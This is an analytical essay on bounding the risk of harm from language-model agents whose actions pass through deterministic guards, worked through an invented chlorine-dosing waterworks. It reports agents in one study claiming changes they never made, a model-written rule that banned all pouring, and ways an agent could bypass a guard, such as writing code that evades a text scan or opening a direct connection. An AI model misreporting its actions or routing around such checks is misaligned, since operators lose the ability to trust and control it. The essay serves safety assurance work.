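# Bounding the probability of harm from AI agents whose actions pass through deterministic checks

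## The agent, the guard and the claim to be justified

An AI agent is software that takes in information, decides what to do and then acts, often without a person approving each step. Many agents now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce an answer piece by piece. If the agent can change settings on physical equipment, a bad answer can hurt people. A common precaution is to place a second, much simpler program between the agent and the equipment to check every proposed action against fixed rules and block any that breaks them. Engineers who build such systems would like to put a number on the remaining risk, for instance by claiming that the system will take at most one harmful action in ten thousand years of operation. Safety engineers were studying whether evidence could justify similar numbers long before language models existed.

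The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its next action. Here it is a language model with random sampling. The model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability, and the software draws one, so the same situation can produce different actions. Operators can set a parameter called temperature to zero so that the model always takes the most probable fragment, but commercial model services still vary in their output, as the AI company Thinking Machines notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The actuator is the device that carries out the action, such as a pump or a valve. The guard is the component outside the model that checks each proposed action and blocks those that break its rules.

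Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, describe language-model agents that adjusted a real air-drying plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. Every command went through one piece of fixed code, which checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setting, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently intervened, and whether the change was too large or too soon after the last one. If the command passed, the code wrote the value, read it back and logged the result. Over 14 runs the agents sent 61 commands, and the code refused 25.

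The 41 per cent refusal rate does not measure how often the agents issued dangerous commands. The researchers had told the agents the goal but not which setting they could change, and 15 of the refusals were for settings not permitted in that run. Eleven of those 15 were attempts to change the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's own documentation advises adjusting together with the permitted setting. The log was also useful because in at least four runs the agents reported changes they had never made.

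A deterministic guard always gives the same verdict on the same input, but that verdict can be wrong. If a programmer enters a dose limit of 40 instead of 4.0, the guard is still deterministic and will pass the same overdose every time. A guard with the right rule can also fail because it has too little information. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) gives the example of an operator asking for a machine speed of 100 revolutions per minute. The command is safe when the protective light beam in front of the machine is clear, but dangerous when something interrupts it. A deterministic check that receives only the text of the command must return the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

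### The waterworks

The running example is an invented but plausible waterworks where a language-model agent sets the chlorine dose. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026) describes a framework in which a language model proposes how much to drain from a tank, and for how long, in a water-treatment environment. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes agents for process plants whose recovery plans must pass deterministic checks before they are carried out, with a fallback if no plan passes.

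The agent issues 100,000 dosing commands a year, of which one in 1,000, or 100 a year, falls outside the permitted limits. Each of these is a demand on the guard, meaning a command it must block. The operator's target is at most 10<sup>-4</sup> harmful doses a year, or one in ten thousand years on average. If every dose outside the limits is harmful and every dose inside them is safe, the guard can miss at most one demand in a million. Treating every dose inside the limits as safe is generous, because such a dose can still be wrong for the water that day.

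Real regulations set both a maximum and a minimum. EPA's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels* (2009) limits chlorine in American drinking water to 4.0 milligrams per litre. For systems that draw on surface water, the federal rule on *Disinfection* in the eCFR, the online edition of the US federal regulations, says that chlorine in the water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. Both figures apply to the residual, the chlorine left after some of it has reacted with whatever is in the water, so an engineer has to translate them into limits on the dose. The example is also stricter than the law, which allows the residual to fall below the minimum briefly.

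Because of the floor, the guard cannot ensure safety by refusing every command. Such a guard would never pass an overdose command, and in many machines that would be enough, since a train can stop and a reactor can shut down. A waterworks has no equivalent safe state, because it needs chlorine to kill organisms that would otherwise make people ill. The same federal rule requires treatment that inactivates 99.9 per cent of cysts of the gut parasite *Giardia* and 99.99 per cent of viruses. After a refusal the pump presumably keeps its last dose, which may be wrong if a storm has changed the water since that dose was set five minutes earlier.

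The works can't always just stop supplying water, either. For systems without filtration, the eCFR text requires either redundant dosing equipment with backup power or an automatic shut-off when chlorine runs low. It rules out the shut-off wherever the state finds that cutting the supply would put health at unreasonable risk or interfere with fighting fires. So a spurious block, the refusal of a safe command, reduces safety as well as convenience. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) makes a related point about agents generally, that unsafe outcomes come from a sequence of actions and their later consequences, and a run of refusals is also such a sequence.

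Official advice is more cautious than the example. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The guarded design arguably complies, since the guard makes the safety decision and the model only proposes actions. But the agencies also want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that changes a dose every five minutes, day and night.

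### Four claims about one risk

People who discuss such a system tend to confuse four quantities. The first is the probability that a given command does harm. The second is the expected number of harmful actions in a year. The third is the probability of at least one harmful action in a year. If each of the year's *n* commands has the same probability *p* of harm, independently of the others, the second quantity is *np* and the third is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The fourth is an assessor's confidence that one of the other three lies below some bound.

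For the waterworks, the first three come out as follows.

| Guard | Harm per command | Expected harmful doses a year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>-3</sup> | 100 | practically 1 |
| Misses 1 demand in 100 | 10<sup>-5</sup> | 1 | 0.63 |
| Misses 1 in 1,000 | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Misses 1 in a million | 10<sup>-9</sup> | 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-4</sup> |

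In the bottom row the last two columns agree to four decimal places, which is why people who work with rare events treat them as interchangeable. They differ in the rows further up, because an expected number, unlike a probability, can exceed 1 and reach values such as 100.

The expected number of harmful doses and the chance of at least one can also differ when events are rare, if harm comes in bunches. Suppose the guard has a fault that occurs once in ten million years and then lets 1,000 harmful doses through before anyone notices. Its worst day is much worse than that of the guard in the table. The expected number is still 10<sup>-4</sup> a year, exactly on target, but the chance of any harm in a given year is 10<sup>-7</sup>, a thousand times smaller than in the table. Even when harm comes in bunches, the chance of at least one harmful dose can never exceed the expected number. A bound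 on the expected number therefore also bounds that chance, which makes it the more useful of the two.

The phrase "at most one harmful action in ten thousand years" makes sense only as a claim about the average rate. If failures are independent, a system that averages exactly one harmful dose per ten thousand years has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one in that time and a 26 per cent chance of causing two or more. Read literally, the limit would be exceeded about a quarter of the time even though nothing is wrong with the system.

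Averages can also mislead by hiding periods of higher risk. If half of the model's 100 bad commands fell in the ten stormiest days of the year, about one command in 55 would be bad on those days and about one in 1,900 on the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) addresses this problem in aircraft. It normally uses an average probability per flight hour, but for a failure that matters only in one phase, such as landing, it tells manufacturers to assess the risk under the conditions of that phase rather than average it over the whole flight.

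The fourth statement causes the most trouble. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the guarded system meets the target of 10<sup>-4</sup> harmful doses a year. The remaining 10 per cent is the possibility that somebody got a limit wrong and the guard misses one demand in 100, which means one harmful dose a year. The assessor's expected number of harmful doses is then 0.9 × 10<sup>-4</sup> + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.1 a year, which is a thousand times the target. Raising the confidence to 99.99 per cent still leaves about twice the target. A statement of confidence in a bound is therefore incomplete unless the assessor also states how much harm to expect if the bound is wrong.

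### Chance, ignorance and the assurance case

The fourth statement relies on an old distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain it with a coin. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world. Nobody can predict the next toss of a coin known to be fair, and studying the coin will not change that. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the world. A real coin may be bent, so its true probability of heads is unknown, but this uncertainty shrinks as more tosses are counted.

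At the waterworks, there is aleatory uncertainty about whether the next command will be one of the bad ones, and epistemic uncertainty about whether the model's true error rate is one in 1,000 or one in 300.

The guard also has a probability of failure on demand. It is deterministic, so it either always works or always fails on a given input, but the inputs it receives vary by chance. Littlewood and Rushby interpret the probability as the proportion of failures in an imagined endless series of independently selected demands. If one demand in a million is of a kind that the guard mishandles, its probability of failure on demand is one in a million, even though it mishandles that kind every time. Whether the guard has any such fault is a separate uncertainty, which engineers express as its probability of imperfection.

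Assessors can describe their epistemic uncertainty by a probability distribution over the unknown rates. The 90 and 10 per cent above were a crude example with two values. Counting the model's errors will narrow the uncertainty about its error rate, at least until somebody replaces the model, but it does much less to establish whether the rules are right. Littlewood and Rushby remark that the detailed requirements for such subsystems are often wrong, and a guard that implements a mistaken requirement will pass a test against that requirement.

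Since no single test covers all this, safety engineers collect their reasons in an assurance case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes an assurance case as an argument from evidence that justifies claims about the system. The argument is a tree, with the claim to be justified at the top, narrower claims supporting it, and evidence at the ends of the branches. The idea of a structured safety case dates from the 1970s, and the layout by claims dates from the 1990s.

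For the waterworks, the top claim would be that harmful doses number at most 10<sup>-4</sup> a year on average. The supporting claims would be that the model proposes no more than 100 bad doses a year, that the guard misses at most one in a million of these, and that no command reaches the pump by another route. A maintenance laptop with direct access to the pump would be what Bloomfield and Rushby call a defeater, a doubt that would overturn the conclusion if it held up. They want the builders of a case to look for defeaters and record what they did about each one. Their worked example matters to anyone who updates models often, because it shows that evidence gathered on the previous version of a system does not support requirements that have changed since.

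Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that very strong claims about a component require a thorough understanding of how it works inside, which nobody has for machine learning. They would therefore trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simple guards that engineers do understand. In its pure form, this approach gives the model no credit. We would have to assume that all 100,000 commands a year might be bad, so the guard could miss no more than one in a billion. The waterworks figures credit the model with its record of one error in 1,000, which allows the guard's miss rate to be a thousand times higher. That credit must be supported by evidence, and it no longer holds if the record stops being representative.

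### Where the aircraft figure comes from

The best-known number in this field comes from aviation, where regulators expect each catastrophic failure condition, normally meaning one that would cause the loss of the aircraft, to have an average probability on the order of 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour or less. At that rate, one aircraft flying continuously would experience any given one of these failures about once in 114,000 years.

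The FAA traces the figure to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of these came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of 10<sup>-7</sup> per hour for all system failures together. Checking a design against that total would have meant adding up every hazard on the aircraft, so they assumed no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. Older European guidance, the JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, states that the number 100 is assumed "arbitrarily".

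The waterworks target is demanding by this standard. A target of 10<sup>-4</sup> harmful doses a year is about 1.1 × 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour, which is eleven times looser than the allowance for one catastrophic condition and nine times tighter than the original budget for all of an aircraft's systems. The 10<sup>-9</sup> in the table above is harm per command, whereas the aviation allowance of 10<sup>-9</sup> is per hour, and the agent issues about eleven commands an hour. Industrial plants mostly use another scale, the safety integrity levels, which sort protective functions into bands of required reliability.

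Aviation regulators have never relied on the probability figure alone. The FAA states that its probability values are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting 10<sup>-9</sup> on paper is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, and the British applied the figure only to combinations of failures. The single-failure rule is hard to meet at the waterworks, because the model proposes a bad dose about twice a week and the guard is then the only remaining protection.

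The JAA guidance also does not apply its numerical methods to software, on the grounds that nobody can feasibly assess the number or kinds of errors that remain after testing. For software, aircraft makers rely on disciplined development, which is more rigorous when a possible failure would be more severe. A chlorine guard is software too, so the aviation precedent does not support a figure of one miss in a million for the guard.

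## What a deterministic check can and cannot stop

The waterworks figure of one miss in a million is based on the assumptions that every dose inside the limits is safe and that every command goes through the guard. Neither assumption holds completely in a real plant, so the guard's error rate is only part of the risk.

### Splitting the risk into four terms

Each harmful command among the year's 100,000 falls into exactly one of three groups. It reached the pump by a route that skips the guard, it went through the guard and broke the rule, or it went through the guard and obeyed the rule. The probability that a randomly chosen command does harm is therefore the sum of the probabilities that it falls into each group.

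Let *b* be the chance that a harmful command skips the guard. Let *a* be the chance that a command breaks the rule and *g* the chance that the guard then passes it, so that *a* × *g* is the chance of a rule-breaking command getting through. Let *u* be the chance that a command obeys the rule and does harm anyway. Then

probability of harm per command ≤ *a*·*g* + *u* + *b*.

The sum is an upper bound because some of the overdoses that get through would hurt nobody.

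Neither adding the terms nor multiplying *a* by *g* requires assuming independence, provided that *g* is the guard's probability of failure on the demands this particular model sends. That condition is easy to break. Suppose the model's usual error is to write a dose as "4,9", with a decimal comma, and the guard reads this as 4 while the pump reads it as 4.9. Then *g* is close to one, even if the guard caught every overdose in a test with a million random numbers.

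The "rule" here means the limits the engineers wrote down, even if the code differs. If a programmer types 40 instead of 4.0, the resulting overdoses count under *g*. If everyone agreed on 4.0 but the correct limit was 3.0, the resulting overdoses count under *u*.

| Term | At the waterworks | Invented figure | Harmful doses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*·*g* | The model proposes a dose outside the limits and the guard passes it | 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.0001 |
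| *u* | A dose inside the limits is wrong for the water that day | 10<sup>-6</sup> | 0.1 |
| *b* | Someone sets the pump from a laptop once a year and gets it badly wrong one time in 100 | 10<sup>-7</sup> | 0.01 |

On these figures, the expected number of harmful doses at the works is about 0.11 a year, or 1,100 times the target. A perfect guard would reduce the expected number by less than a thousandth.

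The formula counts only harm from harmful commands that take effect, so it leaves out harm that follows a spurious block. Spurious blocks therefore need a separate budget.

### Permitted doses that do harm

The simplest source of *u* is a limit that is right on most days but not all. One milligram of chlorine per litre may be enough in a dry June but too little after a storm, when organic matter in the river water uses up the chlorine. A guard that receives only the dose passes it in both cases.

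Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, divide safe operation into three questions: whether a plan fits the user's intent and the policy, whether the surroundings are in a state the designers allowed for, and whether the machine's behaviour stays safe as it runs. They argue that a guard confined to one layer is "categorically insufficient" because the evidence for each question arrives later than the evidence for the one before. For example, a care robot may have a proper order to visit Room 15 but find the room closed for a clinical procedure.

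That claim seems too strong if it means that one program cannot do the job, since a program that runs last also has all the earlier information. Bensalem and colleagues answer that such a program would contain the three stages, which is fair but makes the claim much weaker. The claim is hard to dispute as a point about timing, because a guard that approves or blocks a dose before the chlorine analyser has responded cannot use that response.

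Other permitted commands do harm only in combination. In *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, Koch (2026) points out that an agent may look harmless at each step and still follow an unacceptable path. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) map 262 papers on validating agents and likewise call for evidence about whole sequences of actions.

Suppose the lowest permitted dose at the waterworks is 0.5 milligrams per litre. Five minutes at that setting does no harm, because the storage tank downstream evens it out. But if the agent asks for 0.5 about 46 times in a row, each command passes the check, and after four hours the water entering the pipes may have had too little chlorine for as long as the federal rule tolerates.

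A stateful rule, which takes earlier commands into account, would catch this. The guard could keep a log and require that doses over the past four hours, including the proposed one, average at least 1.0. If the works had been dosing steadily at 2.0, the guard would pass thirty of the low doses and refuse the thirty-first, a little over two and a half hours in.

Refusing the thirty-first low dose leaves the pump running at the thirtieth, so the guard has to set a safe dose itself. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a rule language for agents that allows this. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and what to do if they hold. The response can be to stop the agent, ask a person, carry out a preset action or hand the problem back to the language model. The last option gives up the determinism that was the reason for using the guard.

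In the formula, a better rule moves commands from *u* to *a*, where the guard has a chance to stop them. Suppose the new rule covers permitted commands that make up a share *d* of all commands and are harmful, and a share *s* that are harmless. Then *u* falls by *d*, *a* rises by *d* + *s*, and the bound falls by *d* − (*d* + *s*)*g*. When *g* is small, this removes nearly all of *d* from the bound, and the new spurious blocks, *s*, barely raise it. Wang and colleagues report an extreme case of such blocking, in which they asked a language model to write a rule against pouring liquids with unsafe results and it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

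Some harms are hard to write down as rules. Koch suggests enforcing a requirement at run time only if the relevant facts are observable before the action, the rule is precise, and a later review would come too late. For a purchasing agent, "only approved vendors" and "a person must approve anything above 5,000 euros" meet these conditions, but "supplier ranking should be fair" does not. An instruction to keep chlorine doses appropriate to conditions would also fail until someone turned it into numbers, which might be wrong.

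### A correct check of the wrong rule

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their instrument screens went blank. Littlewood and Rushby trace the blackout to a monitor that checked for faults in one of the aircraft's data buses, the shared lines that carry readings between systems. The monitor could not detect faults directly, so it checked for physically implausible readings, and its designers had counted any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible. The stalled aircraft was in fact rolling that fast. The monitor signalled a fault, and the bus automatically reset, which blanked the displays.

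The monitor had done what its designers specified, and a mathematical proof of its code would have confirmed this. Littlewood and Rushby therefore call its action inappropriate rather than incorrect. They argue that a monitor can check a property perfectly, but that the property is only a stand-in for the event that matters, and works better in some situations than in others. So a monitor's perfection gives little assurance if the property is a poor stand-in.

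Flight 903 was harmed by a needless intervention, and *a*·*g* + *u* + *b* does not include harm of that kind. A bad rule can allow a harmful action or block a necessary one. Joo and Kim's dryer guard refused changes that were too large, which is sensible for a dryer in ordinary conditions. A chlorine guard with the same rule might refuse the large increase in chlorine needed to treat storm water.

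Sometimes a monitor can check a better property. Littlewood and Rushby also discuss an Airbus A340 whose monitor checked for low fuel in the tanks feeding the engines, a weak sign of trouble in the fuel system. They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would reveal a fault much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms. For Flight 903, they doubt that any monitor would have been good enough, and suggest changes such as checksums, which let the receiving computer test whether data arrived intact. At the waterworks, the chlorine left in the treated water is a better property to check than the dose, but the analyser can measure it only after the dose has been added.

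### Routes around the guard

Security engineers call it complete mediation when every action has to go through the check. This keeps *b* small. Koch would usually place the check where the agent's software dispatches a tool call, because the action can still be inspected there before it affects anything outside.

Placing the check there is not enough if the agent can reach the pump another way. An agent that can write and run its own programs may be able to open a network connection directly. One of the guards that Wang and colleagues built searches a program's text for things like file-deleting commands before the program runs, but a program can achieve the same effect with code the search does not cover. They acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would make detection more accurate. Withholding the pump's password from the agent is simpler and probably more effective.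 Koch points out that a list of approved vendors is much easier to enforce on an agent that has only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

The maintenance laptop is harder to deal with, since the works may need it when the guard breaks down. Engineers could move the limits into the pump's own controller, so that they also apply to commands from the laptop. This would turn some of *b* into *a*·*g*, but could block a technician in an emergency.

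### Guards that have to perceive

The smallest *g* an engineer can defend depends on where the guard gets its information. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assuredly guarded if engineers can vouch for its guard and the guard uses no machine learning, either to perceive or to decide. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. The AI can fly it in any way, because a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over at the boundary.

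A self-driving car is usually "unassuredly guarded", meaning that some part of its guard depends on machine learning. The guard may use flawless physics to decide whether a manoeuvre is safe, but it gets the positions of pedestrians from a trained network. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Uber car that killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. In the last six seconds, its software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and never established where she was heading. Even a perfect check of the car's actions would presumably have let it drive on if the check relied on the same information about the road.

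Their report compares eight architectures. Each has one AI component that builds a picture of the surroundings and another that uses it to choose actions, but the architectures have different safeguards. The middle column of the table below shows how most of them would look at the waterworks.

| Guard | Waterworks equivalent | Bloomfield and Rushby's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | The model sets the pump directly | Unassured |
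| Conventional guard with conventional perception | Limits checked against the flow meter and chlorine analyser | Assured |
| Conventional guard that relies on the AI's picture | Limits checked against a trained model's estimate of the chlorine needed | Unassurable |
| Both of these guards | Both checks | Assured by the conventional backup |
| Conventional guard that relies on a picture from two differently built AI systems | Limits checked against an estimate that combines two models | Weakly assured |
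| The same, with several conventional backups for different conditions | Separate fixed limits for dry weather and storms, with a conventional cloudiness meter to choose between them | Assured by the backups |

If two AI systems produce separate pictures and nothing compares them, Bloomfield and Rushby give no credit for the second one.

The waterworks has an advantage here because ordinary instruments can measure flow and chlorine, although the agent and the guard may share a faulty instrument, which is a separate problem. Its engineers will be tempted to improve the fixed limits by letting a trained model estimate how much chlorine the water needs each day. This could reduce *u* considerably, but unless they also enforce the fixed limits, it would replace a guard they can vouch for with one they can't.

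Nuclear plants use a similar arrangement. A limitation system acts when the normal controls drift, and a separate shutdown system acts if the limitation system fails. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system. The limitation system reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

### Dependability and trustworthiness

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer relying on simple guards to trusting the AI, an approach they call the dependability perspective. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek assurance for the AI itself through careful training, fine-tuning, internal safeguards and examination. In the formula, work on dependability mostly reduces *g* and *b*, and work on trustworthiness reduces *a* and *u*.

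Bloomfield and Rushby argue for dependability partly because nobody understands a neural network well enough. They also complain that people on the other side often fail to match their evidence to the severity of the harm. Some speak of existential risk, which would call for stronger assurance than aircraft software gets, but then offer testing and "red teams", groups who try to provoke bad behaviour.

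Their own report contains much of the case for trustworthiness. Simple guards intervene crudely, while a guard with better perception could act earlier and more gently. Simple guards also cover a limited range of harms. Emergency braking deals with a car's forward collisions, but an American study of 5.9 million accidents sorted them into 37 categories, and San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. Reducing *u* requires a better model, because nothing else makes a harm less likely when nobody has managed to express it as a rule.

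Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both perspectives and describe a spectrum between them. The waterworks should surely start with the guard, since without it the model would deliver 100 bad doses a year. Once the guard is good, though, *u* is the largest figure in the first table, and making the guard ten times better would reduce only the smallest.

### What recent guards have achieved

Researchers have built several rule-enforcing guards for language-model agents since 2025, of which AgentSpec is the simplest. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which handles rules about sequences of actions, such as confirming a customer's identity before opening an order. Agent-C records every tool call and its result, translates the rules into logic, and runs an automatic solver to check each new call before releasing it. *VeriGuard*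 (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the rule-checking code and a verification program then tries to prove that the code meets its formal specification.

| Guard | Test | Without the guard | With it | Terms it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Hazardous household tasks for a robot, in ten categories | Robot completed up to 79% in a category | 0% | *a*·*g* + *u*, for the hazards on the list |
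| Agent-C | 50 airline-booking tasks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% broke the policy | 0% | *a* without the guard, *a*·*g* with it |
| VeriGuard | Four kinds of attack on agents, with four language models | 50 to 64% of attacks succeeded | 0% | *a*·*g*, for a fixed set of attacks |

The zeros mean different things. Wang and colleagues wrote their household rules from descriptions of the hazards, so their result shows that such rules can cover known dangers. The test would not have included a harm that nobody had listed. With the rules in place, the robot's success on safe tasks fell modestly, from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

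In their experiment with a programming agent, the researchers gave it 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these (79 per cent), or 91 per cent if one leaves out two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the fault. The remaining misses imply a *g* of about 0.09, though some may belong under *u*. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. Judging a program from its text is much harder than comparing a dose with a limit, and neither figure applies to the waterworks.

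Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, did worse. They stopped 87 per cent of the risky code and prevented five of eight traffic violations. One of the driving rules imposed the bad-weather speed limit only in the fast lane.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record of calls has complied with the rules so far and Agent-C releases another call, the record still complies. The theorem assumes that no other process changes the underlying data in the meantime, which is another form of complete mediation. The perfect score in the table is therefore expected, and it mainly confirms that the software does what the theorem describes.

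Kamath and colleagues also report zero harm in 34 scenarios where a user pushed for something forbidden. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful task in five of the 17 retail scenarios. But they count a run as harmful only if it also broke the policy, so full compliance guarantees zero harm and the test could not have detected *u*. The runs without a guard do give rough evidence about *a*. GPT-5 broke the policy in 8 per cent of ordinary retail tasks and 29 per cent of airline tasks. These are not rates per command, because a task contains many commands. Both models date from 2025 and have since been superseded.

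When Kamath and colleagues rewrote their policies in AgentSpec's language, AgentSpec achieved compliance in only 65 to 86 per cent of ordinary tasks. Wang and colleagues, who created AgentSpec, might have encoded the policies better, but a guard's score evidently depends heavily on which rules it has to express.

VeriGuard's proofs cover the code that checks an action, but not the extraction of that code's inputs. A second language model extracts these inputs, such as the recipients of an email, from the agent's text. In the instructions that Miculicich and colleagues give the system, a sample message mentions one recipient by name only, and the sample output gives an email address for her that is not in the message. A rule against writing to outside addresses would then be applied to a guessed address. VeriGuard is therefore unassuredly guarded in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, however good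 the proof.

The experiments don't show that the proofs stopped attacks either. A plain language model, asked whether each action complied with the policy, also cut successful attacks to zero. In a test that added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, successful attacks had already fallen to zero before formal verification was added. VeriGuard's measurable advantage was that agents completed 12 to 23 percentage points more of their legitimate tasks than with the plain model. Warning the agent was less effective than blocking its actions. When Miculicich and colleagues told the agent about a violation and asked it to plan again, without blocking anything, about 12 per cent of attacks succeeded.

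Some other designs give a probability instead of a guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues describe Pro2Guard, which estimates risk from a learned statistical model of the agent, and Agent Behavioral Contracts, which give the probability that a rule will hold over a given number of steps. They also note that Agent-C and VeriGuard check only intent and policy, not the state of the world or the machine's behaviour. The state of the world and the machine's behaviour are the main sources of *u* at the waterworks.

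None of the experiments on the three guards measured *b*, and none was large enough to support a figure like one in a million. Kamath and colleagues ran each of 115 retail tasks three times. A guard that let one run in a thousand go wrong would have about a 71 per cent chance of completing all 345 runs without a failure.

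## Estimating how often the model proposes a harmful action

The published tests of guards covered a few hundred tasks each, but the waterworks needs figures for events that may happen once in a million commands. Commands that break the rule (*a*) are fairly common and easy to count, so estimating their rate takes less evidence than estimating the rate of permitted commands that do harm (*u*), which are rare and hard to recognise.

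### Counting violations

Engineers can measure *a* by applying the rule to a log of the doses the model proposed and counting the violations. A year's log at the works contains 100,000 commands and about 100 violations. If the violations are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.8 to 1.2 per 1,000 commands. Storms make the rate less certain than this interval suggests. If half the violations fall on ten stormy days, a year with twenty such days would produce about 150, so the engineers should report separate rates for dry and stormy weather.

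The log has to be recorded while the agent is working with its guard, because a refusal puts the model in a different situation than if its bad dose had gone through, and it may respond by proposing another bad dose. Human supervision also affects the count. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which discusses when an agent may start acting without approval, points out that a supervised trial measures the failure rate under review, but the operator needs the rate without review. A chemist who corrects every poor dose also keeps the water in a state that is easy for the model to handle.

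To estimate *u*, someone has to find the harmful doses among the permitted ones using analyser readings, laboratory samples and expert review, because no rule can pick them out of the log. At the hypothetical rate of one in a million, the works would average one such dose every ten years, so the most likely count after a year is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each command does harm with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* commands all turn out harmless is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

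*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A system with a rate above 3/*n* would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing the clean record, so statisticians call 3/*n* a 95 per cent upper confidence bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

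The rule of three is accurate enough to use even for small tests. It gives bounds of 15 per cent after 20 clean trials and 6 per cent after 50, close to the exact bounds of 13.9 and 5.8 per cent given in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning. After ten clean trials the exact bound is about 26 per cent, so even an agent that gets one command in four wrong could have produced that record by luck. For this reason, *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* rejects "ten clean approvals" as a standard for letting an agent act alone.

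| Rate to rule out, per command | Clean commands needed (95% confidence) | Clean commands needed (99%) | Commands needed if one does harm (95%) | Time for a clean record at the waterworks (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>-3</sup> | 2,995 | 4,603 | about 4,700 | 11 days |
| 10<sup>-6</sup> | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 30 years |
| 10<sup>-9</sup> | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 4.7 billion | 30,000 years |

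A clean first year at the works therefore limits *u* to about 3 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, or three harmful doses a year. The operator's target is 30,000 times lower.

### Why testing alone falls short

Bloomfield and Rushby make the same argument for aircraft with a different calculation. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure is only about one half. (If every failure probability was equally likely beforehand, the exact chance after *n* clean trials is (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1).) It would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years, to have even odds that a system meets a failure rate of 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

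Specialists have agreed on this for decades. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, reached the same conclusion for both ordinary and fault-tolerant software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also found that models which extrapolate from a program's improving record still require excessive testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of the state of the art. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest level, but acknowledges elsewhere that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

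One part of the argument is weaker for language models. Engineers can send a model river readings without waiting for a real river to produce them, and they can query thousands of copies at once. If a call cost one cent, three million calls would cost $30,000 and three billion would cost $30 million. At that price, the number of trials needed would not stop engineers from establishing a rate of one in a million.

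Kaur is less hopeful, and takes 100,000 independent trials as a practical ceiling. Suppose an assessor runs that many to tell a given harm rate from one half as large. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even seeing no harm in any trial shifts the odds between the two rates by less than a factor of two. The ceiling is an assumption about budgets, however, and cheap simulation could raise it. The harder problem is determining whether three million simulated commands provide as much evidence as three million real ones.

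### What a clean record takes for granted

Bloomfield and Rushby list the conditions under which a clean record counts as evidence. Engineers must draw the tests at random from the operational profile, the probability distribution of situations the system meets in real use. The judge of each outcome must be correct, and the future must resemble the past.

Suppose the works replays three million recorded situations, all from dry months, and the model proposes no harmful action. That result would give no information about how the model behaves in storms. If the model chose a harmful but permitted dose once in 100 commands on the ten stormiest days, it would do so about 27 times a year. Kaur shows more generally that, without some assumption linking the test situations to the real ones, a test that finds no harmful actions places no limit on harm in use.

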